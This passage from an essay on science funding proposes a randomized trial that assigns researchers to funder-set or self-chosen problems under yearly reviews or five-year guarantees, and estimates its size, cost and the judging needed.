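A funder could learn much more by assigning its methods at random. Researchers would apply once, on the understanding that they might receive any of four kinds of funding, all worth the same amount:

| | Yearly reviews that can end the funding | Five years guaranteed |
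|---|---|---|
| **The funder sets the problem** | A strict DARPA program | A DARPA program with Jackel's patience |
| **The researcher chooses the question** | An open grant with milestones | Something like a Howard Hughes appointment |

Comparing the rows would show the effect of who chooses the question, and comparing the columns would show the effect of funders' patience. Earlier studies have usually not separated these effects from each other or from the effect of the amount of money. The trial would have to follow every participant, including those whose projects failed or who refused the terms they were offered.

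The trial would have to be large. If 1% of open grants and 2% of set problems led to a major advance, it would need about 2,300 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. At NSF's average award in the MIT data, the 4,600 projects would cost about $2.6 billion, more than a third of what NSF's research account receives in a year, though the agency would have spent much of this on research anyway. A trial that measured a more common outcome could be smaller. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take about 700 projects in each group and cost less than $800 million.

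Assigned problems also make a trial harder to design, because projects that share a bad problem will tend to fail together. A trial with a thousand researchers and one program manager would mostly test the manager. A trial of 2,300 projects, with 25 teams on each problem, would need 92 problems, ideally each with a different manager. DARPA has only about 100 managers across all its fields.

The judges should not know how each project got its money, and they should look at results more than once. After five years, they could ask experts which results had surprised them and which methods other groups had started using. After 10 and 20 years, they could check which results later work depended on.

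The organizers would also need to find out what researchers did with the money, because someone assigned a problem might pursue another question, as Capecchi did, and someone with an open grant might choose the same problem the funder would have assigned. NSF's planned Office of Metascience could run the half of the trial in which researchers choose their own questions. For the half in which the funder sets the problems, NSF would need either DARPA's help or managers who can design programs as DARPA's managers do.
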